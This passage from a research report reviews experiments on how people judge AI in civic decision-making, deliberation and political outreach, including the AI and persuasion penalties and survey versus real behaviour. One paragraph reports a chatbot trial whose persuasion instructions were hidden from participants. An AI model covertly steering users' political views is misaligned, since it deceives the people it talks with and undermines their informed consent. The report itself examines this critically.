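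Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich measured all three in an experiment about the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 unpaid volunteers from a German survey panel read one of three accounts of how the EU sets its budget. In one, politicians decided; in another, an AI system decided alone; and in the combined version, the AI suggested a budget and politicians approved it. Every participant saw the same chart of the same budget. The table lists the statistically significant differences from the politicians-only version, on a five-point scale.

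| What participants judged | AI suggests, politicians approve | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for citizens to take part (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Likelihood of reaching the EU's goals (output) | No clear difference | −0.22 |
| Approval of the decision (output) | No clear difference | −0.35 |

Starke and Lünich expected AI to improve ratings of a budget's results, since many people think of AI as objective and good with data. Instead, people approved of the same budget less when an AI had set it alone than when politicians had. When politicians and an AI set it together, it rated as well on process and results as the politicians-only version, but lower on participation, where even the politicians-only version averaged 1.90 out of 5. The volunteers were more educated than the German public, so the averages may not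 hold for everyone.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, found a similar pattern in a more concrete case. In the summer of 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a council of citizens proposed the sites, and in the other, an AI proposed them using technical data and information about local acceptance. A regional authority made the final decision in both. People rated the AI version 0.23 points lower for participation on a five-point scale, but ratings for process and results did not differ clearly.

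This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because a citizens' council is unusually participatory. Lünich and colleagues say that the gap might be smaller if AI were compared with ordinary planning procedures. The result is still useful for civic repair, because the AI in this scenario did take residents' opinions into account, but indirectly and out of their sight. People seem to value participation they can see more than the use of data about their opinions.

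The researchers also described the energy supply as a matter of national security to half the participants, to test whether urgency would make people more willing to accept AI. This framing had no detectable effect. People's trust in AI mattered more to their ratings of the process when AI was involved, so a city whose residents distrust AI should expect a worse reception than these averages suggest.

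### Perceived and actual legitimacy

All of these experiments measure perceived legitimacy, or perceived fairness, which is close to it. Ratings cannot establish whether an authority has the right to decide, which is a moral question. People can see an authority as legitimate when it lacks that right, or as illegitimate when it has it.

A process can seem legitimate without being so. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two further experiments about judges, with 7,651 participants. They found that the fairness gap between human and AI judges disappeared when a human judge reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers call the danger "human-washing," since a judge who approves a recommendation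 after barely looking at it could make a flawed algorithm acceptable to the public.

Conversely, an elected council may read every letter about a bypass, publish its reasons and vote within its legal powers, and opponents of the road may still call the consultation a sham because they lost. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) measured the effect of this kind of self-interest on fairness ratings. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read that an algorithm would decide who earned a qualification for better-paid work. Some read that the algorithm made similar numbers of errors for different demographic groups, and others that it was much less accurate for some groups. Each worker then learned, at random, that they had passed or failed. Passing raised fairness ratings more than bias lowered them,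 so workers who passed under a biased algorithm rated it fairer, on average, than workers who failed under an unbiased one.

People can also disagree about what fairness requires. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 people on hiring and on release before trial. Participants of all political leanings liked algorithms that treated groups equally and disliked those that favored historically privileged groups. They split over algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups. For hiring, liberals rated these as positively as the equal-treatment algorithms, while conservatives rated them as negatively as those favoring privileged groups. The split partly reflected disagreement about which groups, if any, are marginalized.

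A developer of civic tools could easily run into the same disagreement. The Habermas Machine gave extra influence to minority opinions, which some residents would see as protection for people who are usually ignored and others would see as unfair bias. An average fairness rating would not show this split.

### From decisions about people to tools for talking

Comment summarizers and AI mediators do not decide who is jailed or hired, so only some of these findings apply to them.

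The wish for voice carries over most directly to consultations, because their purpose is to hear people's views. English planning stakeholders complained that no person would read their submissions. The respect account explains this complaint better than the error-correction account does, since people could object even if the summary were perfectly accurate. The hiring experiment suggests that publishing better accuracy figures would not fully answer the complaint, but it does not show what would, because its participants were not sending opinions to a council.

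When a tool only summarizes a resident's letter, she has no decision to appeal, but a chance to check and correct the summary would probably have much the same value. The critique round in the Habermas Machine gives participants a similar chance to respond to a group statement. Participants in its trials rated the AI's statements fairer than a human mediator's, but they were judging the wording, not the procedure.

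The fairness gap is unlikely to be the same size in a council consultation. John Smith always lost his case, and research on human decisions suggests that people care most about procedure when the outcome goes against them. Nobody has lost anything while a council is still collecting views, so residents may be fairly relaxed about an AI summarizer at that stage. Their objections could grow once the council approves the bypass and its opponents start asking who read their letters. A survey taken during the consultation would miss any such increase.

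The combined arrangements in the EU and wind-turbine experiments are the closest match to a consultation, where humans still make the final decision. They suggest little damage to how people see the process or its outcome, and a modest loss in how far people feel they can take part. That loss may depend on whether AI replaces participation or adds to it. A summarizer that lets a council skip its public meeting resembles the AI that chose wind-turbine sites from data, while a mediator that lets a thousand people comment on a draft gives them a say they would not otherwise have. Neither experiment tested a participatory tool like the mediator. European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 workshop on such tools, which are meant to help citizens understand and influence EU policy.

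People also have less reason to take part in a consultation they distrust than to apply through a hiring system they distrust. The job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but their belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and intended to apply anyway, presumably because they needed a job. Residents with similar doubts about an AI summarizer can choose not to write in, so the same level of doubt could reduce participation in a consultation more than it reduces job applications.

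## The penalty for AI in public deliberation and political outreach

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured this reluctance in two experiments, the closest yet to civic repair. In Germany, they asked people about joining a public discussion that either AI or humans would help to run. In the United States and Britain, they asked people about talking with either a human campaigner or a campaign's chatbot. In both experiments, ratings fell when people read that AI rather than a person would do the task, a drop known as an AI penalty. Interest in taking part fell only in Germany, but Americans and Britons rated the chatbot worse than the human campaigner in almost every other respect.

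### Which tasks Germans would leave to AI

The German drops of 0.30 points in interest (about 0.15 standard deviations) and 0.29 points in expected quality (about 0.22 standard deviations) are averages over twelve tasks. In the published version of the study, 47.4% of interest ratings were above the middle of the seven-point scale with humans in charge, compared with 40.0% with AI in charge. An AI-run discussion would therefore interest about 84 people for every 100 that a human-run one would. The share of expected quality ratings above the middle of the scale fell from 56.9% to 47.5%.

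Some tasks concerned who takes part and what they discuss. Others involved processing what participants say, by summarizing contributions, highlighting or mapping arguments, or adding up opinions. The rest involved moderating the discussion, such as by fact-checking, or making it easier to join, such as by translating. People were especially hesitant about AI that processes what participants say, but they rated AI about the same as humans at fact-checking.

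This surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, because researchers mostly see summarizing and mapping arguments as AI's best contribution to public discussion, and fact-checking as harder for it. But it fits the Capability–Personalization Framework, which predicts more acceptance for checking facts than for condensing people's views. The AI in the fact-checking description would also summarize material for participants, so summarizing as such can't be the whole objection. People may accept AI condensing documents but still dislike it condensing what they and their neighbors have said.

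The results for single tasks are less certain than the average. Each version of a task received only about 460 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a gap of less than a quarter of a point, and AI fact-checking may carry a small penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also had not planned the task-by-task comparison. Still, the tasks that people resisted AI doing are the ones councils most want to automate. A comment summarizer does one of them, and the Habermas Machine combines several.

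Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked the 761 respondents who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI-run discussion, about 41% of the sample, to explain why. A language model sorted the written answers, finding distrust or fear of AI in 45% of them and a preference for dealing with humans in 13%. The respondents who preferred humans seem to object on principle. Those who distrust or fear AI are harder to classify, since they may think it makes mistakes or may suspect whoever controls it.

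### Who carries the penalty

The penalty varies widely between people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured four attitudes to AI on seven-point scales: how much good people expect it to do for society, how much risk they see in it, how often they use it, and how humanlike they think it could become, for example by developing a sense of humor. They then estimated how much each attitude changed the penalty on interest in taking part, holding the others constant. The last column of the table multiplies that change by the attitude's standard deviation to show how the penalty differs for someone one standard deviation more favorable to AI than average.

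| Attitude to AI | Change in the penalty per point | Standard deviation | Change for a more favorable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects more benefits | +0.074 | 1.35 | +0.10 |
| Sees less risk | +0.125 | 1.33 | +0.17 |
| Uses it more often | +0.035 | 1.66 | +0.06 |
| Thinks it could be more humanlike | +0.100 | 1.54 | +0.15 |

Someone who is one standard deviation more favorable on all four attitudes gains 0.48 points, which would turn the average penalty of −0.30 into a slight preference of +0.18 for the AI-run discussion. Someone one standard deviation less favorable on all four would have a penalty of −0.77, more than twice the average. Replacing human moderators with AI therefore widens the gap in interest between these two people by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

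Someone who rated AI's benefits as highly as possible, but was average on everything else, would still be 0.06 points less interested in the AI-run discussion. Someone who rated its risks as low as possible would be 0.15 points more interested. A council that wanted to reduce the penalty might therefore do better to address residents' fears about AI than to advertise its benefits, although the experiment did not test whether changing these attitudes would change the penalty.

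If the four attitudes are normally distributed, the coefficients imply that between 12% and 27% of the population show no AI penalty, depending on how strongly the attitudes are correlated. That is enough people to fill a pilot project with volunteers and mislead its organizers about how the public will respond.

Attitudes to technology in general made little or no difference to the penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured them on two scales, with questions such as whether technology helps people manage their time and whether it adds to their stress. Even at the edge of the margin of error, a one-point difference on either scale changed the penalty by no more than about 0.04 points. The objection in this experiment is therefore to AI specifically, and people who like everyday technology share it. The result does not rule out opposition to technological fixes, because the questions were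 about technology in a person's own daily life. Someone can like their phone and still think that software should not be used to settle political disputes.

### A new kind of unequal participation

Organizers of public discussions already struggle to attract people who have little interest in politics. The German results confirm this, since people who were more interested in politics or enjoyed thinking hard were keener to take part whoever was in charge. Income and education made no clear difference, perhaps because saying yes in a survey requires neither time nor money. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that AI adds a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not.

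They also say that this divide cuts across familiar divides in education and social background. That claim has weaker support than the divide itself, because their main model did not test whether the penalty differs by income or education.

The divide would do the most damage where people's opinions about the subject are correlated with their opinions about AI. If a council used AI to run a discussion about a proposed data center, residents who fear AI would be more likely both to oppose the project and to skip the discussion. The discussion would make the project look more popular than it is, even if the AI treated every comment fairly. On a subject such as parking, their absence might not change the result much.

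### Informing and persuading in the United States and Britain

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) moved from public discussions to political campaigns, where the person making contact may want to change the other's mind. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person first named a political or social issue that mattered to them, such as immigration or healthcare. The average importance rating for these issues was 6.46 out of 7 in the United States and 6.22 in Britain.

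Participants then imagined that a campaign on the other side of this issue had contacted them. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned descriptions, in which either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot aimed either to inform or to persuade. In the informing versions, the campaigner or chatbot shared information, answered questions and left the rest to the participant. In the persuading versions, the campaigner or chatbot tried to change the participant's opinion with "persuasion techniques" and adapted the arguments to what the participant said.

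The table shows how much AI and persuasion each changed the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.23 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
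| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the sponsor | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

The last two columns show a persuasion penalty, the drop in ratings when contact aims to change minds. Its largest effect, about half a standard deviation, was on the feeling that the contact threatened one's freedom. Reactance theory predicts this effect. It holds that people feel resistance when someone seems to threaten their freedom to choose or to hold an opinion, and that they feel it more strongly the more the opinion matters to them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore expect a smaller persuasion penalty on issues that people care less about.

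AI did far less than persuasion to make people feel that their freedom was under threat. Its largest effects were on acceptability and opinions of the sponsor, each of which it lowered by about 0.4 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that people see a machine as the wrong kind of participant in a political conversation. In a separate, unplanned analysis, AI raised agreement with the statement that this is not how campaigns should operate by about 0.37 standard deviations in both countries, while persuasion raised it by 0.21 in the United States and 0.28 in Britain. Persuasion also seems improper to many people, and AI also makes some feel less free, but the sizes of these effects differ.

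Part of the persuasion penalty may come from the wording. The persuading version mentioned techniques and tailored arguments as well as the goal of changing the participant's mind. This sounds more calculating than a campaigner saying "I'd like to convince you," and could have put off people who would have accepted an open attempt to argue.

Earlier American research also suggests that people are wary of AI in political conversation. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked 1,199 Americans about fifteen uses of AI by campaigns. Sixty-eight percent were worried about campaigns automating their interactions with people, almost the same as the 69% worried about deceptive robocalls. Only 50% were worried about AI that helps a campaign allocate resources.

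The finding about sponsors may not extend to political parties. In an experiment from the same research with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, reading that one party's candidates had used AI to deceive voters did not lower participants' opinions of that party. Loyalty probably protects a party that people already know, whereas the 2026 experiment asked about an unnamed organization on the other side of an issue. A new civic group offering an AI mediator would lack that protection, because most residents would have no prior opinion of it. Reading about deceptive campaign uses did increase opposition to AI itself. In a further experiment, 38% of people who had read about such uses supported an immediate stop to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of people who had read nothing.

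### The penalties do not compound

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that AI would make persuasion worse. A human who tries to change someone's mind has to face that person and risks losing their respect, but a machine risks nothing and can repeat the attempt with thousands of people. A pretest had pointed the same way, with AI making a difference of 0.35 points for informational contact and 0.75 points for persuasive contact.

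The main experiment did not support the prediction. In Britain, the AI penalty was smaller when the contact was persuasive. AI worsened opinions of the sponsor by 0.63 points when the contact was informational and by 0.33 when it was persuasive. Its effect on the perceived positive impact fell from 0.51 points to 0.12, which could be due to chance. This may be because people who already dislike an approach have less goodwill to lose.

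In the United States, none of these differences was statistically significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that persuasion is a more normal part of American politics, so the two penalties operate more independently there. But the American estimates are in the same direction as the British ones on all six ratings, though weaker, and the two countries may not differ. Either way, there is no sign in the data that the penalties multiply each other.

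Smaller penalties can still add up. In the United States, a chatbot that persuades was 1.08 points less acceptable than a human who informs, and in Britain the gap was 1.12 points. These gaps equal 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. A depolarizing chatbot that openly tried to change people's minds would resemble the persuading chatbot, the least popular of the four versions.

The AI penalty was largest for informational contact, so a neutral service that explains both sides of a dispute may lose more by using AI than a partisan campaign would. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch see this as a challenge to the hope that people will judge nonpartisan chatbots more kindly. But the informational contact in their experiment came from an opposing campaign, and people might be more generous to a library or an election office.

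### Why interest fell in Germany but not elsewhere

Participants in both experiments answered almost the same question about how interested they would be in taking part. The German penalty was 0.30 points, while the data from the other two countries rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think interest in the campaign conversations was already too low to fall much further. Few people want to discuss an issue they care about with someone from the other side, and average interest was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain. This can't be the full explanation, because average interest in Germany was only slightly higher, at 3.95, and it still fell when AI was in charge. In Britain, persuasion lowered interest by 0.23 points, so AI could have lowered it too.

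Differences in design probably played a part. The German respondents rated both AI and humans, while the American and British participants saw only one or the other. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people are less favorable to AI when they compare it directly with a human, so the German design may have enlarged the penalty. That would not explain why the American and British participants penalized AI on every other rating.

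The British results suggest another reason. Average interest in a conversation meant to inform was about 4.0 with a human and 3.8 with an AI, while interest in one meant to persuade was about 3.6 with a human and 3.8 with an AI. AI seems to have lowered interest in informational conversations and slightly raised it in persuasive ones, and these effects canceled out in the average. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. The 0.24-point drop for informational contact is close to the German result, and a public discussion is more like informational contact than like a campaigner trying to win a vote.

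Some people may find a chatbot easier to talk to than a person when they expect an argument. Among British participants, those who usually avoid political conversations were more open to AI. Someone one standard deviation more avoidant than average would be about 0.2 points more interested in the chatbot than in the human, while someone one standard deviation less avoidant would be about 0.3 points less interested. The pattern among American participants was similar but not statistically significant.

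An experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) supports this explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes with someone from the other party and spending some time thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the time spent thinking about death after each choice to measure how much of it participants would accept to avoid the conversation. Participants had to do whatever they picked in the final round. Their aversion to the conversation was about half as strong when an AI played a typical member of the other party as when the partner was a real person.

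People seem to consider a political chatbot a less proper conversation partner than a human, but they also dread talking to it less. In a public discussion, a chatbot offers little relief from awkwardness and takes away some of the feeling of being heard that people come for. That relief may matter more in an argument with an opponent.

### What the penalties mean for a depolarizing chatbot

The German result applies most directly to a chatbot used in a public process, such as one that prepares residents for a town meeting on a divisive plan. Some residents, mainly those who distrust AI, would stay away because of the chatbot. Unless the organizers gave them another way to take part, the people at the meeting would be more comfortable with AI than the town as a whole.

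The American and British results are more relevant to a chatbot that talks with people one at a time. Using AI may not reduce the number of people who agree to talk, but interest would be modest with either a chatbot or a person. Participation figures could also mislead organizers, because a chatbot might talk with as many people as volunteers would while lowering participants' opinion of the organization and making them more inclined to avoid its next message.

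The people a depolarizing chatbot most needs to reach may judge it most harshly. In the United States, participants who felt colder toward people with opposing views were more critical of AI contact and of its sponsor. This pattern was mostly absent in Britain. Left-leaning Americans also penalized AI more than right-leaning ones did, although Castelo and Ward (2021) found that conservatives are less comfortable with AI. The two parties could therefore respond differently to the same chatbot, and if one refused to use it, only the other party's hostility would soften.

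A developer could try to avoid the persuasion penalty by presenting the chatbot as a source of information, but that would be dishonest if its purpose is to change people's opinions. In Walter's Ukraine trial, the instructions to persuade people toward the middle were hidden, so the results don't show how many would have agreed to the conversation if they had known. In Walter's immigration trial, plain text matched the chatbot, and that text would avoid the AI penalty if people wrote it.

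It is also easier to get people to start a conversation with a chatbot than to leave them satisfied with it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were most satisfied after talking with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party and agreed with them. The versions that narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties were less satisfying, and left people less willing to discuss politics with the group the chatbot represented. The difference in willingness arises partly because people generally prefer to talk with their own side. But it also appeared when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, which that preference can't explain. Users were mostly civil throughout, but their lower satisfaction is a problem for any tool that depends on people coming back.

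## Whether stated preferences predict what people do

Most of the evidence that people resist AI in civic life comes from asking them about tools they had never used. If their answers overstate their resistance, a council might give up a useful tool for fear of a boycott that would never happen. But a council that ignores accurate answers could end up with only people comfortable with AI taking part.

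### Imagined tools and real choices

People lose nothing by rejecting a description in a survey. A real invitation to the Germans who were less interested in AI-run discussions would have come with a date, a fee and a subject that affected them, and any of these might have mattered more than who ran the session. Surveys could also overstate interest, since someone who politely ticks 4 out of 7 may throw the real letter away.

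*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded less favorably to AI than to humans by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29), which is small by Cohen's rule of thumb. The gap was 0.12 in business operations and management, but 0.40 in social welfare and 0.45 in law and public safety, two areas closer to a council's work.

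Zehnle and colleagues argue that aversion often results from how researchers study it, and that it shrinks as experiments become more realistic. Their detailed results, published as *Descriptive Statistics*, give this claim modest support. Aversion was 0.14 where researchers measured behavior and 0.23 where they did not. It was 0.16 where participants had a real incentive, such as money, to choose what they preferred, and 0.22 where they had none. Both differences fit the claim but could be due to chance. Aversion was slightly higher in field settings than elsewhere (0.25 against 0.21), though only 21 of the 440 effects came from the field.

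Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis, which probably covers many of the same experiments, found that people were less favorable to AI when researchers measured behavior instead of attitudes. Hypothetical questions therefore do not seem to be the only cause of aversion to AI, and it is unclear whether they exaggerate it.

### Answering on behalf of society

People asked directly about AI may say what they think a decent person ought to say. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) tested for bias indirectly with 529 people, mostly university students in seven countries. Each participant saw fifteen scenes in which a car that could not avoid a crash hit one group of pedestrians to spare another, and rated the driver's decision from one to five stars. Some read that the driver was human and others that it was an AI. The crashes varied at random, so a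 lower average rating for the AI would reveal a bias without anyone having to admit it.

The researchers found no bias against the AI's decisions, which scored 0.10 stars higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant then rated a general statement that it is acceptable to let either experienced drivers or autonomous cars make ethical decisions. The cars scored 0.66 stars lower than the drivers, though the size of the gap depended on the statement's wording.

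| How the researchers asked | AI compared with a human driver (stars) |
|---|---|
| Rating the driver's decisions in fifteen crashes | +0.10 |
| General statement, with no added wording | −0.80 |
| "Regardless of what society may think," in your personal opinion | −0.38 |
| Regardless of your personal opinion, "according to society" | −0.82 |

People gave almost the same answer to the plain statement as to the one about society's opinion. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko used this to estimate how much of a plain answer reflects beliefs about society. Ratings for the plain and personal versions differed by 0.42 stars, and those for the personal and social versions by 0.44. Society's supposed view therefore had a weight of about 0.96, on a scale from 0 (people reported only their own view) to 1 (they reported only society's). The estimate is rough because only about 90 people rated each version, and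 the calculation assumes that the extra words did not change how people rated human drivers.

About half of the aversion remained when people gave their personal opinion. The crash ratings also measure something different from the statements, because a person can agree that a car made the right choice and still think that no machine should be making it. Similarly, a resident might like an AI's draft of a group statement but object to an AI running the meeting. The experiment shows that people judged the AI's decisions by much the same standard as a human's, but not that they accepted the AI as a decision-maker.

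People's beliefs about what others think can also affect their behavior. A resident who would not mind an AI-run meeting may stay away if she thinks her neighbors would mock it. A council could ask residents for their own views and their guesses at their neighbors' views. If most people privately accept AI-run meetings but think others reject them, publishing the result might reduce opposition.

Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's second experiment shows that opinions of an AI also depend on how it is introduced. They asked 563 people in four countries to rate only AI drivers. Some first voted in a mock referendum on allowing AI to make ethical decisions, which always passed. In Japan and the United States, these voters rated the AI's decisions 0.28 stars higher than did people who had read nothing about its introduction, but in Bolivia and India they rated them 0.22 stars lower. The researchers attribute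 the contrast to the quality of political institutions. The experiment covered only four countries, so other national differences could explain this. Even so, a survey that doesn't specify who is introducing a tool will miss effects of this kind.

### What people picture

People who answer the same question about AI may be judging different things. On October 30, 2025, the survey publisher Second Raven asked 500 American adults whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks (*What Do People Really Think About AI?*). Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, but others had pictured virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

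The bigger division was between people who had thought only about their own lives and the 36% who had also considered society. In the first group, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% in the second. People gave their reasons after their answers, so some may have chosen reasons to fit. Still, the split suggests a problem with asking residents about "AI in public consultations", because some will picture a handy summary and others mass unemployment.

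What researchers call software seems to matter less than whether they ask about software or robots. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion was between 0.17 and 0.24 whether the software was called an algorithm, an assistant or a system, compared with 0.83 for robots. Describing what a tool does would probably clarify a question more than replacing "AI" with a gentler word.

### An idealized human

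Surveys rarely specify how good the human alternative is, so respondents can imagine a patient, fair and well-prepared facilitator. Zehnle and colleagues found an aversion of 0.27 when the alternative was a human expert, and none (0.01 in AI's favor) when it was a non-expert. Aversion was 0.38 when the same people judged both the AI and the human, compared with 0.19 when each person judged only one.

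According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Alice Siu, who works on online deliberation at Stanford University, told an event that some human moderators add too much of their own opinion even after repeated training, which can deter people from saying what they think. The researchers in the German experiment compared AI-run discussions with human-run ones but not with no discussion. People who prefer a human moderator might still prefer an AI to no discussion, which is the alternative in a town with no money for moderators.

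### Shrinking aversion and souring polls

Aversion to AI fell over time in Zehnle and colleagues' data. The table compares two periods, and negative numbers mean that people responded less favorably to AI than to humans.

| Type of response | Published 2015–2019 | Published 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| Judgments, such as how competent it is | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
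| Behavioral responses | −0.32 | −0.19 |

By the 2020s, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but their feelings and behavior still favored the human. The decline in the behavioral preference for humans is small enough to be due to chance. Researchers also tested different tasks in different years, which may explain part of the decline.

Gallup and Quinnipiac found American opinion of AI worsening in 2026, while Rutgers found that use of it had grown. These findings are compatible with the decline in aversion, partly because the newest experiments in the meta-analysis appeared in 2023, before opinion worsened.

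Pollsters also ask what AI will do to the country or to daily life, while people in experiments usually compare an AI with a person at one task. Someone can find ChatGPT excellent for drafting letters and, for that reason, expect it to take her daughter's job. Second Raven's split between personal and social concerns is consistent with this. As people come to think AI is more capable, they can doubt its performance less and fear its consequences more.

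*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery, cyber defense and weapons. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. But people were less supportive when AI would affect their own lives directly, especially if it would take over something they already did themselves. Residents already write their own letters and handle their own disputes with neighbors, so they may not want AI's help with either, even if it becomes more widely used elsewhere.

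By early 2026, the decline in aversion to AI had not extended to political conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured a drop in acceptability when a chatbot replaced a human campaigner, and it was about as large as the average aversion in the late 2010s. A council should not assume that this aversion will fade on its own.

### What people say after using the tools

Since 2018, more than 30,000 people have used the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform to hold video discussions, usually in groups of 8 to 15, without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. People who want to speak join a visible queue, and each gets 45 seconds by default. The software prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes and polls the group on whether to move on. AI transcribes the discussion, flags abusive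 remarks to human supervisors and identifies arguments the group has neglected. The software's role is closer to timekeeping than to AI mediation, because it offers no opinions and writes no summaries.

In 2023, Gelauff and colleagues reported that participants in one of these discussions were about as satisfied as people at a comparable in-person event with human moderators. But the two events had different participants, and this or other differences between the events could have hidden an effect of the moderator.

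A Finnish experiment in November 2023 avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to discussion groups. In this "citizens' parliament," 671 Finns spent a weekend discussing drug policy and fuel taxes (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). Of these, 237 joined online groups on the Stanford platform, 234 joined online groups with a human moderator, and 200 met face to face with a human moderator.

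Jäske (2024), one of the researchers, presented early results showing that more than 90% of participants were satisfied with the event. Satisfaction was highest in the face-to-face groups and lowest in those with the automated moderator. People in the automated groups also rated the moderation least impartial, and were least likely to feel heard by others or able to say what they really thought.

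In Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, the organizers' public summary, Grönlund plays these differences down, saying that the setting does not seem to have had a significant effect on people's experience of the discussions. The two accounts may differ mainly in emphasis, since small gaps can coexist with high satisfaction in every setting. The gap in feeling heard still matters, because research on procedural fairness would predict it. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund report that people still learned about the issues and changed their opinions in the same direction in all three settings.

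Users of AI mediators have given more favorable ratings. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine study slightly preferred its statements to a human mediator's, and approved of them more after the machine had revised them in response to criticism. People preferred the consensus statements of another DeepMind system to human-written ones more than 65% of the time, according to *Toward building deliberative digital media*. However, these are ratings of finished texts, while the Finns were judging the experience of spending a weekend with an automated moderator.

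### People who never find out

Good ratings from users may be weak evidence of what everyone else thinks, because users choose to take part. The Finnish organizers sent 30,000 invitations, and 2,333 people (7.8%) signed up. Nobody knows what the rest would have thought of the automated moderator. Participants also received €200, whereas people aren't paid to attend an ordinary town meeting. On the Stanford platform, polling firms recruit participants and the organizers pay them, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026).

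This objection is weaker for the Finnish ratings than it first appears. People volunteered for a citizens' parliament, not for a trial of AI, and Jäske reports that they joined mainly because they wanted to improve democracy and had received a personal invitation. The organizers assigned them to a moderator by lot. The automated groups were therefore probably not made up mostly of AI enthusiasts, and their ratings are a fair guide to what willing citizens think of an automated moderator.

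The other half of the objection is harder to answer. People decide whether to attend before they have used the tool. A resident who expects an AI moderator to ignore her will stay at home and never learn that most participants were satisfied. The Finnish experiment could not count such people because it randomly assigned participants only after they had signed up.

Experience may not change many minds either. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, participants rated real answers from the BBC debate program *Question Time* alongside answers that AI had written in the speakers' place. Before learning that some answers came from AI, most participants believed that AI could not contribute anything valuable to public debate. More than 90% kept their opinions after they found out. Those who changed their minds became more favorable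 to AI in debates but also saw a greater need to regulate it.

### An experiment with real invitations

To find out whether stated aversion to AI keeps people away, researchers would need to invite residents to a real meeting. They would draw a random sample of a town and randomly split it into two groups before sending any letters. The letters would be identical except for one sentence, which would truthfully say that either a trained person or an AI will run the discussion. The results would include everyone who received a letter, whether or not they attended.

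A study in Singapore, *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019), came close to testing whether having an AI moderator affects participation. The researchers assigned people to versions of a discussion platform with different levels of moderation and emailed each person a link to their version. Of more than 1,200 people invited, 510 logged in at least once. If the researchers had told people in the emails whether a human or an AI would moderate, differences in log-ins between the versions would have measured the effect.

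Suppose 7.8% of people accept the letter about a human facilitator, as in Finland, and an AI facilitator lowers interest by 0.15 standard deviations, as in the German experiment. If interest follows a bell curve, about 5.8% would accept the letter about an AI facilitator. The experiment would need about 2,600 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, far fewer than the Finnish organizers sent.

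A third group should receive a letter saying that a random draw will decide whether they get a human or an AI facilitator. People who accept and then get the AI have not chosen it, so if they rate it lower than people who knew from their letter that they would get an AI, self-selection is inflating the usual ratings. A fourth group could receive only a form for written comments, which would show how many residents an AI-run meeting attracts whom a council without facilitators would miss.

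The researchers would then invite everyone who attended to another meeting a month later and record who returned. They would need to send more than 2,600 letters of each kind, because that many would bring only about 200 people to the human-run meetings and 150 to the AI-run ones. If about half of them came back, the study would be likely to detect a difference between the return rates only if it were at least around 15 percentage points.

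## How public opposition stops or changes a deployment

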